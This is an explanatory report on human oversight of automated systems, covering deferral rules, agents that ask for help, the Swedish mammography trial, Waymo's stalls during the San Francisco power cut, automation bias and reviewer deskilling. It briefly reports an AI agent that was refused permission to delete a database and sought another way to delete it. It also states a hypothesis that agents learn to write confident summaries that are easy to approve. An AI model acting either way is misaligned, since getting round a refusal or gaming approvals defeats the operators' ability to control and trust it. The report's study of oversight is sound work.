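Here d is 1 if the person decides the case and 0 if the model does. During training d can take values between 0 and 1, so that the program can improve the deferral rule gradually. Because the program adjusts the model and the rule together, the model can specialise. Greater accuracy on claims that the caseworker will decide makes little difference to the outcome, so training improves the model mainly on the other claims.

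Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, turned the choice between person and system into an ordinary classification problem by adding "ask the person" to the list of possible answers. A model for benefit claims would choose between approving, refusing and asking. In training, asking counts as correct whenever the caseworker got that claim right. They proved that with enough data and a flexible enough model, this training leads to the best possible rule. If the caseworker's time is free, that rule is to ask whenever she is more likely to be right than the model's best answer.

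The training data are hard to get because the organisation needs people's answers to many cases with known outcomes, and as with loans and parole, it may never learn the outcomes of the cases people refused. The rule is also fitted to the particular staff in the data. If the caseworker who was good at self-employment claims leaves, the system will keep sending those claims to her replacement, even if the replacement is worse at them. Once deferral begins, the organisation no longer sees how staff would have decided the cases the system keeps, so it can't tell whether the rule still makes sense unless it sends staff some of those cases too.

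### Confident errors on unfamiliar cases

The deferral rule can only use an estimate of the system's chance of error. On an unfamiliar case, the estimate may be 3% when the true chance is 40%. Since 3% is below the 10% threshold, the rule leaves the case with the system, where the expected loss is $400 instead of the $100 it would have been with the person. An example is the refugee surgeon whom the employment model gave an 88% chance of finding work.

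The person may well err more than 8% of the time on such cases too, but sending them to the person would still help as long as that error rate is below 38%. A reviewer can therefore be quite bad at unfamiliar cases and still be worth asking, if somebody can identify those cases.

A routine check of the system's confidence may not reveal the problem. Suppose the system reports a 3% chance of error on each of 1,000 cases, and 30 turn out wrong. The estimate matches the overall error rate. But if 20 of the cases were unfamiliar and the system got eight of them wrong, its error rate was 40% on those and about 2% on the rest. Learning to defer has the same weakness, because the training data contain few or no unfamiliar cases to show how well the person or the system handles them.

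### Novelty detectors, fixed rules, audits and a way to pull cases

A novelty detector measures how much a new case differs from those the system learned from, for example by comparing it with the most similar past cases. The organisation can send the most unusual cases to a person even when the system is confident. This can lose money if the detector flags too many ordinary cases. Suppose ten of 1,000 cases are unfamiliar, and the system errs on 40% of those and 3% of the rest. A detector that catches seven of the ten saves $300 on each, or $2,100 in total. If it also flags 5% of the ordinary cases, about 50 of them go to a person at an extra cost of $70 each, or $3,500 in total. If it flags only 2% of them, the extra cost is about $1,400 and the detector is worth having.

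A detector also can't react to anything that isn't in the file, such as the car plant closing or the hip patient's daughter travelling to Spain.

Fixed rules work for exceptions that people can name in advance. An employment office could send a caseworker the file of every claimant who is waiting for a foreign licence to be recognised, and every file whose identity number appears twice. Such rules require few resources and don't depend on the system's confidence, but they miss exceptions that nobody has thought of. Someone must also be responsible for removing them when they no longer help.

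Random audits can find problems that no rule covers. The organisation has a person decide a random sample of, say, 2% of the cases the system would have kept. This will miss most individual errors, so it is mainly useful for discovering patterns. If 100 of 10,000 kept cases are unfamiliar, an audit of 200 will include about two of them. Small differences between the expected and observed number of errors also mean little. If the system reports an average error chance of 3%, the auditors should find about six errors in 200 cases, but they would find ten or more about 8% of the time even if the 3% were correct.

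Finally, staff need a way to pull a case out of automatic handling when they know something that isn't in the file, as when the nurse hears about the trip to Spain. The people affected should have one too, particularly if no staff member sees the case before the decision takes effect. This only helps if somebody answers in time, so the organisation should measure how long people wait and how many of the pulled cases it decides differently.

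### Agents that ask for help

An agent decides whether to defer in the middle of its work, when it can carry on alone or ask a person for a fact, a preference or a check. Unlike in ordinary deferral, it then finishes the task itself.

Kiyani and colleagues measured how well three language models made this choice on four kinds of task. They had each model answer with and without help, so they knew when help would have improved the result. Left to decide for themselves, the models failed to ask in 11% to 71% of the cases where help would have made a difference. Four of the twelve combinations show how differently they went wrong:

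| Model and task | Cases where help would have corrected the answer | Cases where the model asked | Share of correctable cases where it didn't ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, mathematics | 4.2% | 65.4% | 14.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, medical diagnosis | 34.1% | 47.1% | 52.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini, questions about tables | 16.7% | 30.0% | 63.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, medical diagnosis | 10.6% | 23.4% | 70.8% |

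On mathematics problems, Gemini asked questions about 15 times as often as it needed to, and still failed to ask on one in seven of the problems where asking would have helped. An agent that asks many questions can therefore still fail to ask when it needs to.

Kiyani and colleagues propose a separate program that decides for the agent. They prove that if the chance that help would improve the answer were known, the best policy would be to ask whenever it is above some threshold. Since it isn't known, the program estimates it and corrects itself as it goes:

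1. It gives the case a score between 0 and 1 for how likely help is to improve the agent's answer.
2. If the score reaches the threshold, the agent asks. If not, the agent still asks at random in a small share of cases, often 10%.
3. Whenever the agent has asked, the program checks whether the help improved the answer.
4. It lowers the threshold if a random request turned out to help, and raises it slightly if a request above the threshold did.

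Without the random requests, the program can't learn what the agent missed. Each one stands for about ten similar cases, so it has a large effect. Suppose the organisation will tolerate missing 20% of the cases where help matters, and the program adjusts the threshold in steps of 0.01 times the estimated error. A random request that helps lowers the threshold by 0.07, while a helpful request above the threshold raises it by 0.002. The threshold settles where these movements balance. The program can also use the results to improve its scores.

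Kiyani and colleagues set the tolerated share of missed cases to the share each model had missed by itself, then compared how often the agents asked for help. Scores that the program learned from the text of the task led to fewer requests in all 12 combinations. The models' own confidence was unreliable as a score, and on one task it led to far more requests than the model would have made unaided. The experiments show that the method can save people's time at the same rate of missed cases. An organisation that wants fewer missed cases can set a lower target, but it will have to answer more requests.

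It is less clear how well this would work with real staff. In the experiments, help came from the facts in a dataset, database queries or a stronger model, never from a live person. The three models are also old, and newer ones may be better at detecting when they need help.

The measure of missed help also leaves out cases where help turns a right answer wrong. When Qwen received more clinical information, its diagnostic accuracy fell slightly, from 37.4% to 36.9%. The information corrected 10.6% of its answers, so it must also have turned about 11% from right to wrong. An organisation that adopts the method should count these cases too, for the same reason that it counts bad overrides.

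Kiyani and colleagues prove that the share of missed cases stays near the target whatever kinds of cases arrive, but the guarantee is loose for a small organisation. With 10% random requests, steps of 0.05 and 95% confidence, their formula allows the share to exceed the target by up to 69 percentage points after 1,000 cases in which help would matter, and by about six points after 100,000. The program came close to its target in the experiments, so the formula is probably pessimistic. The guarantee also covers only the average over all cases, so an agent could meet the target while missing every case of a rare but dangerous kind.

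### Breast screening in Sweden

The Swedish MASAI trial is good evidence that a system can divide cases usefully without deciding any of them alone. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each woman's mammogram. The researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women either to this standard double reading or to screening with AI support (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*).

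The AI gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of examinations at each score. One radiologist read those with scores from 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious areas in the image, but radiologists were told to turn the marks on only at the end of their reading. They could see the risk score from the start, so their opinion was not fully independent of the AI.

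The arrangement also included several of the safeguards described above. Under a fixed rule, radiologists were to call back the 1% of women with the highest scores, unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. They could refer a difficult case to a meeting where two radiologists decided together. The software failed to analyse 342 examinations, and those women got the standard care.

| | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
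|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women called back | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers found between screenings | 82 | 93 |

Radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers per woman screened, without a significant increase in false alarms. Their working time may have fallen by less than 44%, since the remaining readings may have taken longer.

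The last row comes from the trial's final results, published in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026). Interval cancers are found after a clear screening and before the next one, or within two years of the last scheduled one, so they show what screening may have missed. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers had decided beforehand to accept an increase of up to 20%, and the trial narrowly ruled out a larger increase. It did not establish that AI support reduces interval cancers. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* nevertheless reports "12 per cent fewer" without mentioning the uncertainty.

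Gommers and colleagues also report that screening with AI found 80.5% of all the cancers detected at or between screenings, compared with 73.8% for screening without it. Most of the improvement comes from the 76 extra cancers found at screening, since only 11 fewer were found between screenings. Some of the 76 would probably have turned up at the next screening, and others might never have caused harm. Hernström and colleagues found that most of the extra cancers were small invasive ones that had not reached the lymph nodes, and that there was no increase in the least aggressive early type. This makes it more likely that finding them was useful, but showing whether the women live longer will take more time.

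A radiologist still read every examination, so a cancer that the AI wrongly scored as low-risk could still be caught. The MASAI trial can't show whether that reader was necessary, because no group of women had their scans read by AI alone. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that in ScreenTrustCAD, AI alone found about as many cancers as two radiologists (ratio 0.98, confidence interval 0.93 to 1.04). MASAI also tested the risk scores and the image marks together, so its results don't show how much each contributed.

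### The San Francisco power cut

A mammogram can wait until a radiologist is free, but a car at a junction needs an answer quickly. On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis there, had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but sometimes sent a request for a person to confirm that it was safe to go. So many requests came in at once that a backlog formed, and the delayed answers added to the congestion.

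SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that more than 1,500 Waymo cars stalled at junctions or in traffic lanes. People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. Stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) cites company data showing nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes. The number of cars may be lower than either figure, because one car can stop several times.

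The hotline that emergency services use to report problems to Waymo also failed under the load. City dispatchers called it 31 times, and emergency staff once waited 53 minutes on hold, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*.

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving vehicle safety, told Fortune (2025) that this appeared to be an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. This fits Waymo's account that the cars could generally handle a dark signal and that it had added the requests for human confirmation as a precaution during early deployment. The requests had worked in smaller outages, but with a larger fleet and a third of the city dark, they became a cause of the problem.

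Each request may have been reasonable for a single car. But the cars all met the same unusual situation at the same time, so their requests were not independent. The cars also got in each other's way. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society points out that clearing a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if assistants deal with each car separately.

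Waymo has since given its cars more information about power cuts so that they can proceed "more decisively", and told the city it now has a system for dealing with the most urgent problems first. If the cars ask for help less often, the queue will be shorter, but assistants will check fewer decisions in conditions where the cars have less experience. Whether this is safe depends on how often the assistants' answers prevented a mistake, which Waymo's account doesn't include.

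People's answers can also be wrong. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a 2026 report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office on seven companies, cites a federal investigation involving a Waymo car that illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after a remote assistant gave the car incorrect information. Waymo had said that its cars can reject an assistant's suggestion. The person's error rate in the deferral rule has to include such mistakes.

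### How many people the requests need

The average number of people busy with requests is the number of requests per hour multiplied by the minutes each one takes, divided by 60. If each request takes three minutes, 50 requests an hour keep an average of 2.5 people busy, and 1,000 keep 50 people busy.

Even in a normal hour, 2.5 people's worth of work needs more than three people if the answers are urgent, because requests arrive unevenly. The standard queueing formula, which assumes that requests arrive at random and vary in length, gives an average wait of about four minutes with three people on duty and under 40 seconds with four. An organisation that staffs for the average will therefore seem efficient but leave many agents waiting.

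No reasonable amount of spare staff time would cover an hour in which 1,000 requests arrive. Four people who spend three minutes on each request can answer 80 an hour, so 920 would still be waiting at the end. Clearing them would take another eleven and a half hours, even if no new ones came in.

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 remote assistance staff were on duty worldwide in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. They only respond to requests and don't watch the cars continuously. This may be plenty on an ordinary day, but 1,000 three-minute requests an hour from one city would occupy 50 of the 70. The real load during the power cut is unknown because Waymo has not published the number of requests, and all seven companies refused to tell Markey's office how often their cars need help. A city would need those figures, broken down by hour,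 to judge whether a fleet could cope with an earthquake.

A supervisor can reduce the load by answering many requests at once. During a power cut, they could confirm that all cars in the affected area may treat dark signals as four-way stops, which would replace hundreds of separate confirmations. Exceptions, such as a junction where a police officer is directing traffic, would still need individual answers.

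The organisation can also let the deferral threshold rise as the queue grows, since waiting adds to the cost of asking a person. In the earlier example, if a long wait adds $300 to the cost of a deferred case, the threshold rises from 10% to 40%. The system then decides more of the doubtful cases itself, and people see only the most doubtful. This makes sense for a customer's refund, but it would be reckless where a wrong answer could kill someone, unless the system can safely do nothing.

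Many office decisions can safely wait until a person is available. A benefit claim, for example, can usually stay open until Monday if payments continue in the meantime. A car that stops in a traffic lane, however, can block an ambulance. Several companies told Markey's office that their cars are designed to pull over if they lose contact with a remote assistant, but this assumes that the cars can reach the roadside without help. An organisation should therefore test for overload before it happens, for example by sending a thousand simulated requests to the usual number of staff and checking what the system does with those that nobody answers.

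## Keeping reviewers attentive, independent and practised

Even when a doubtful case reaches the right reviewer in time, she may just agree with the system. She may trust it too much, or have seen its answer before she thought about the case. She may have approved 200 other cases that day, or know that objecting will get her into trouble. After a year of reviewing this way, she may also have lost some of the skill she was hired for. Most remedies take time or lead to more wrong overrides, so an organisation has to check that they do more good than harm.

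### Accepting a wrong answer

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, studied an extreme form of automation bias that they call "cognitive surrender", in which people adopt an AI's answer as their own with minimal scrutiny. In their first experiment, 359 people each tried seven puzzles that had a tempting wrong answer, such as the bat-and-ball problem. A third worked alone. The rest could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly instructed to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, with a short rationale each time.

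| | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| People working alone | 45.8% |
| People with a chatbot that had the right answer | 71.0% |
| People with a chatbot that had the wrong answer | 31.5% |

People consulted the chatbot on just over half of the puzzles and followed it 80% of the time when it was wrong. They were also more confident than people working alone (77% against 65%), and their confidence didn't fall significantly when more of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

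The 80% figure overstates the chatbot's influence, because its wrong answers were the ones people tend to give anyway, and people working alone got more than half of the puzzles wrong. The drop in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure. People consulted the chatbot on only about half of the puzzles, so when they did consult it, a wrong answer probably lowered accuracy by about 27 percentage points.

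Access to the chatbot still helped on average. People who had it got about 51% of the puzzles right, more than people without it, even though it was wrong about half the time. By the same figures, it would have had to be wrong on almost two-thirds of the puzzles before access lowered people's scores. Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026) accepts that deferring to AI may be entirely rational in well-defined tasks where the AI is more accurate. But an organisation pays a reviewer to catch the AI's errors, and a reviewer who defers because the AI is more accurate on average may catch very few.

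AI advice can also stop people from admitting that they are unsure. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports this effect even when people had an incentive to be accurate. The AI in that study was almost always wrong, so the effect may differ with a system that is usually right. The effect matters for oversight because a reviewer's "I don't know" often prompts a second look at a case.

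Trained staff make similar mistakes at work. According to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*, Amazon said after a series of outages that only one incident directly involved AI tools. In that incident, Amazon said, an engineer had acted on inaccurate advice that an AI agent took from an outdated internal wiki.

### Seeing the system's answer first

Anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to the first answer one sees, can affect even a reviewer who examines the case carefully. Suppose a nurse who read a patient's file by herself would put the risk of readmission at 30%. If she sees the system's estimate of 10% first, she may settle on 15%. If her 30% estimate would have reflected a fact the system lacks, most of the benefit of that fact is lost.

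*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which people agreed with an AI more often when they saw its decision before forming their own. The size of this effect is hard to measure, because people who use advice sensibly also move towards it. When the radiologists saw an AI's predictions, their assessments moved 18% closer to those predictions but became no more accurate on average, which suggests that they moved in the wrong cases. Shaw and Nave's experiment can't separate anchoring from automation bias, because participants could open the chatbot before or after they had thought about a puzzle.

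### Hundreds of approvals

In June 2026 Eric Brandwine, a vice-president at Amazon Security, told The Register that people who must repeatedly approve an AI agent's actions do a good job at first, then an okay job, "and pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job" (quoted in Hembree, 2026, *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing*). He compares them to hospital staff who run to every alarm on their first day and stop responding after enough false ones. He calls this "normalization of deviance" (The Next Web, *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing because humans stop paying attention*). People take a shortcut, nothing terrible happens, and the shortcut becomes normal.

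This is an experienced engineer's opinion, and the reports of the interview contain no error rates. Hembree also points out that Amazon has a commercial interest in this view, because customers can run many more agents on its services if nobody has to approve each step. According to Clubic's *Pourquoi Amazon ne veut plus d’humains pour surveiller certaines IA*, Brandwine objects to frequent approvals but does not want to abolish human oversight.

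His view is therefore compatible with Amazon's decision three months earlier to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted code. An engineer who reads a few changes a day has a very different job from someone who answers several requests a minute, but a growing workload can turn the first job into the second. PC Gamer's *Amazon owns up to needing more human oversight over AI code* (2026) reports that Amazon had laid off more than 30,000 people since October 2025, and quotes a long-standing employee who called the growing workload "untenable".

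*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) found that clinicians became about 30% less likely to accept a reminder with each additional one they received during a patient's visit. Acceptance also fell by about 10% for every five-point increase in the share of reminders that were repeats. However, responses to newly introduced reminders did not decline over time. This suggests that pointless repetition does more damage than receiving reminders over a long period, though the study was observational. It also measured how often clinicians ignored a computer, whereas a tired reviewer of an AI agent is more likely to agree with it, since in both cases people do whatever takes the least effort.

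### Too little time or authority

Shaw and Nave's second experiment gave some participants only 30 seconds per puzzle. Without the chatbot, they got 32.6% right, compared with 46.9% for people with unlimited time. The hurried participants didn't follow the chatbot's wrong answers more often than the others did, but when they rejected one they were less likely to find the right answer. Across the three experiments, time pressure cut the share of wrong answers that people corrected from about 18% to 6%. Some of this drop may be because the researchers counted running out of time as a mistake. An organisation that only counts overrides could miss the problem, because hurried reviewers may still object to the system but have worse reasons.

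Time limits can also penalise reviewers for disagreeing. Suppose a caseworker has four hours for 120 files, or two minutes each, and every override requires a form that takes 12 minutes. If she overrides five decisions, she has about 94 seconds for each of the other files. Her manager will see that she is slow but probably won't know about the errors she prevented.

More time doesn't help a reviewer who lacks the power to act. Adam Hart saw the dialysis catheter and knew what it meant, but still needed a physician to step in. An organisation can let a reviewer stop a case for an hour on her own authority, even if someone else makes the final decision. Mitchell and colleagues recommend removing targets that reward output over scrutiny, and choosing reviewers who don't benefit from an approval.

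### What the remedies cost

The table gives illustrative costs for 1,000 files, assuming that a proper assessment takes four minutes:

| Remedy | Reviewer's time | Effect on wrong overrides |
|---|---|---|
| Record one's own judgement first | About 67 hours for all files, 7 for a tenth of them | More, if the reviewer is less accurate than the system and sticks to her answer |
| Show what the system didn't see, and ask about it | Under 6 hours at 20 seconds a file | More, if weak signs start to look like exceptions |
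| Explain each answer | About 8 hours at 30 seconds a file | Fewer if the explanation shows why an odd answer is right |
| Show the system's confidence | About 1 hour at 4 seconds a file | Fewer, if high confidence usually means a right answer |
| Plant 20 errors | About 80 minutes, plus the time to write them | More, if reviewers become suspicious |
| Review only 50 important files, at 10 minutes each | About 8 hours in total | Fewer, because the reviewer sees fewer correct answers |

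**Recording one's own judgement first** should prevent anchoring. Mitchell and colleagues recommend it but report no results of their own. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) lists a related experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, which forced people to think about an AI's nutrition suggestions. Mitchell and colleagues cite that experiment for the finding that people may dislike systems that reduce their over-reliance.

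If a reviewer judges independently but is less accurate than the system, the system will usually be right when they disagree. When her first answer differs from the system's, the case should therefore get a second look, perhaps by a colleague, and not be decided in her favour automatically. Shaw and Nave's second experiment shows how independence can lower accuracy. With unlimited time, people who used the chatbot at most once solved 51.5% of the puzzles. Regular users solved 80.0% when the chatbot was right and 20.4% when it was wrong, so the two groups did about equally well with a chatbot that was wrong half the time. If it had been right 90% of the time and people had behaved the same way, the regular users would have scored 74%. The participants chose how often to use the chatbot, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

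**Prompts about unrecorded facts** have weaker support than one might expect. In the 2023 experiment *Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables*, their effect depended on how much people already knew about the subject, and they did not reliably improve predictions. A plausible reason is that a prompt can only remind reviewers of what they already know, which doesn't help one who has never spoken to the patient's family. A general question such as "Is there anything the system doesn't know?" may also encourage her to override the system just because the patient looks tired. It is probably better to ask whether she knows who will be at home this week, and to accept "no" as an answer.

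**Explanations and confidence displays** made no significant difference in the meta-analysis of human-AI experiments. Mitchell and colleagues warn that explanations can be wrong, anchor people's judgments and increase misplaced trust. Shaw and Nave suggest both explanations and confidence displays as ways to encourage careful thought, but didn't test them. Their chatbot's wrong answers came with explanations that people mostly accepted. A confidence display can help a reviewer decide where to spend her time, if the system doesn't show high confidence in wrong answers about unfamiliar cases.

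Warnings have a similar problem. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, gave 400 people a language model's advice on law-school admission questions and numerical estimates. They tried adding a disclaimer, highlighting uncertain passages, and implying an answer without stating it. These measures made people rely less on wrong advice, but generally didn't make them better at telling good advice from bad. A reviewer who becomes more sceptical of everything will catch more errors but also reject more correct answers.

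**Planted errors** are known mistakes that an organisation inserts into a reviewer's work to see whether she catches them. The organisation must remove them before they take effect. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a reviewer who misses one could take a break, change tasks or be retrained, but they report no trial of this.

With planted errors, reviewers can also get quick feedback when real outcomes take months. Shaw and Nave's third experiment suggests that such feedback could be valuable. Some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% for the others, and only 7.8% of its right answers, compared with 12.4%. It is unusual for people to catch more errors without rejecting more good advice. The experiment can't show whether the money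 or the feedback caused the improvement. Wrong advice still harmed these participants, who got 45.5% of the puzzles right when the chatbot was wrong and 64.2% when they had no chatbot.

The chatbot's errors were far more common than those of most installed systems. If a system makes five errors in 1,000 files, planting 20 more makes errors five times as common, and the reviewer may learn to expect them. With only the five real errors, a reviewer who catches half of them does more harm than good if she spoils more than about one correct answer in 400, so a little extra suspicion can cancel the benefit. The organisation should therefore count how many correct files she overturns as well as how many planted errors she finds. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that managers may use the data to judge performance.

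**Fewer but weightier reviews** are the only remedy in the table that can save time. Suppose an agent asks for 400 approvals a day, four of them for harmful actions, and the reviewer spends half a minute on each request. She takes 200 minutes, catches one harmful action and wrongly blocks eight harmless ones. If fixed rules settle 380 of the requests, she can spend ten minutes on each of the other 20 in the same total time. If those 20 include three of the harmful actions, she may catch all three and wrongly block only one request. The rules let the fourth harmful action through without review, so the organisation still needs to audit what they allow.

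Amazon uses several layers of such rules. Some actions are always forbidden, each agent has a maximum set of permissions, and software narrows those permissions for each task. According to The Next Web, none of this is foolproof. Brandwine describes an agent that tried to delete a database to upgrade it and, when refused permission, looked for another way to delete it. He says agents do much better when told why an action is forbidden. A reviewer's refusal should therefore include a reason, which takes longer to write but may save her from refusing the same thing again.

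Mitchell and colleagues also suggest letting an agent finish a logical unit of work and then reviewing all the changes together. A reviewer can see from 30 related edits whether the plan made sense, which is hard to judge one edit at a time. This works for changes to a draft or a test copy, but not for payments, which would go out before the review.

### Bainbridge's ironies

Fitts and his co-authors worried that people who watch machines get bored. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why they also get worse at the work. She wrote about process plants and aircraft, where designers automated whatever they could and left the operator to monitor the equipment and take over when it failed. Taking over requires skill, and people keep a skill by using it. An experienced operator who has only watched for a year may therefore be inexperienced when the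 alarm sounds, and the problem is then likely to be harder than usual.

Bainbridge also pointed out that the first people to monitor an automated plant had usually run it by hand. Their successors would not have that experience, so a system could appear to work well for years by relying on skills that nobody was replacing. She concluded that the most reliable systems may need the greatest investment in training, since their operators get the least practice. She suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short time in every shift, or giving them a simulator.

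Her paper is mainly an argument, supported by research on attention and skill in industrial settings. It applies most clearly to jobs where a person has to take over the whole task. A caseworker who approves or rejects a recommendation may need less practice at calculating benefits, as long as she can still recognise a wrong answer.

### Colonoscopies before and after AI

The best-known evidence of skill loss among professionals who use AI comes from Poland. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four centres that introduced software to mark possible polyps during the examination. Afterwards, doctors did some colonoscopies with the software and some without. The researchers measured how often the examinations found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer:

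| | Colonoscopies | At least one adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Three months before AI, unaided | 795 | 28.4% |
| Three months after, unaided | 648 | 22.4% |
| Three months after, with AI | 734 | 25.3% |

The unaided rate fell by six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so inexperience does not explain the fall.

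The study compares two periods without randomly assigning doctors to use AI, so something else may have changed between them. The total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, and busier doctors may have looked less carefully. The patients may also have had fewer adenomas. Even with AI, the detection rate was lower than before its introduction. Perhaps the doctors' skills had declined and the software only partly made up for it, but a heavier workload or healthier patients would produce the same pattern.

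Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built over thousands of examinations. The doctors may instead have got used to waiting for the software's marks, a habit they might drop after a few weeks without it. A better test would randomly assign doctors to work with or without the software and measure both groups again after a year. Until then, the study is a good reason for hospitals to track doctors' unaided performance, but weak evidence about how much skill they lose.

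### Does overseeing agents degrade the overseer?

Mitchell and colleagues apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and put it more strongly, writing that "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent produces plans, tool calls and text faster than a person can review them, so the reviewer starts to skim and approve, thinks less about the work, and gradually loses the ability to judge it. If the developer treats the reviewer's approvals as a sign of success and trains the agent on them, the agent may learn to produce confident summaries that are easy to approve.

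The paper is a position paper with no experiment of its own, and the evidence it cites supports some of these steps better than others. In research on software developers, even experienced ones treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. This is direct evidence that overseers take shortcuts, but not that their abilities declined. The evidence of decline comes mostly from people who use AI to do a task, such as writing an essay. Brain activity measured during essay writing is also a poor indicator of whether someone can spot a dangerous command. Developers' reports that the work is stultifying show that they are bored, but are weak evidence that they have lost skill, because people are poor judges of their own skill.

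The training loop is a plausible hypothesis, because people do prefer agreeable systems, but Mitchell and colleagues cite no case in which tired overseers made an agent worse in this way. They also consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that people using a search engine evaluate a document, while people overseeing an agent must decide whether to let it act in the middle of a long plan. This is a good reason to expect overseeing agents to be harder, but it doesn't show that practice won't help.

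Even if this question remains unsettled, reviewers who do the underlying work less often get less practice at it, and an organisation can measure whether their unaided results get worse.

### Practice, rotation and newcomers

Marx and colleagues use the term "intentional inefficiency" for occasionally giving people tasks that a system could do alone. In the earlier deferral example, the average case cost $45 if the system decided it and $100 if a person did, so giving staff 50 randomly chosen cases out of 1,000 would cost an extra $2,750. The organisation can also use these cases to check its deferral rule.

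Where an extra mistake could seriously hurt someone, staff can practise on old cases with known outcomes and get the right answer immediately. This works for skills such as reading charts, but it doesn't maintain every skill a nurse needs, such as noticing when a patient's daughter looks doubtful.

Rotation means moving reviewers between tasks, or between assisted and unassisted versions of the same task. Mitchell and colleagues recommend it to counter fatigue and loss of skill, but they did not measure its effect on either. The best interval between rotations probably depends on the work. Someone who reviews benefit claims can change tasks every hour, but someone who supervises a long-running agent needs to know what the agent has already done, and every handover risks losing that knowledge.

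Newcomers are a harder problem because they have no skill to maintain yet. The child-welfare screeners who caught some of their tool's errors had learned the job before the tool arrived. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) reports that generative AI reduced both the time students spent on mathematics problems and the knowledge they built. The paper contrasts generative AI with calculators and spreadsheets, which leave the reasoning to the student. The same mechanism could easily affect trainee caseworkers, although, unlike students, they have colleagues to learn from and see the consequences of their decisions.

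A cautious employer can have newcomers decide cases unaided first, then show them the system's answers and discuss the differences. The newcomers can start approving the system's decisions once they catch a reasonable share of its known errors. This slows training, and people who want the system to save money may resist it. It also requires somebody who can teach the job, so the employer has to start before the last experienced staff leave.

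### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers high-risk systems, which include many of those used in hiring and in deciding on public benefits. It requires providers, the companies that develop such systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The people in charge of oversight must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and detect when it behaves abnormally;
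- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation or stop it safely.

The measures must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting. When a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other biometric features, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for areas such as policing and border control. Under Article 26, organisations that use high-risk systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

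These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), the duties for high-risk systems now start on 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the act, such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

Article 14 sets no minimum time for a review and no share of errors that a reviewer has to catch. Wilson and colleagues write that the legal meaning of effective oversight is not yet clear. Reviewers who are aware of automation bias can still give in to it, and a stop button does little to help a reviewer who has 300 requests waiting. An organisation that wants to show its oversight is effective will need evidence of what its reviewers catch, and can use the extra time to collect it.

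### Signs that a review is nominal

Three measurements can suggest that reviewers are just approving what they see. Each can also have an innocent explanation:

| Sign | Innocent explanation | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no overrides | The system makes few errors, or staff correct its inputs before it decides | Have someone else decide a random sample without seeing the system's answers |
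| Very short reviews | The cases are easy, or the reviewer read the file elsewhere | See whether reviews take longer on difficult cases |
| Missed planted errors | The errors were unrealistic, harmless or impossible to see on the reviewer's screen | Give the same cases to experienced colleagues with plenty of time |

It is easy to misjudge a reviewer from a small sample. If a system makes five errors in 1,000 files and a reviewer catches half of them without overriding any correct decisions, there is a 61% chance that she will override nothing in 200 files, but less than a 1% chance in 2,000. A good reviewer who catches 80% of planted errors will miss at least two out of five about a quarter of the time, but will hardly ever miss ten out of 20.

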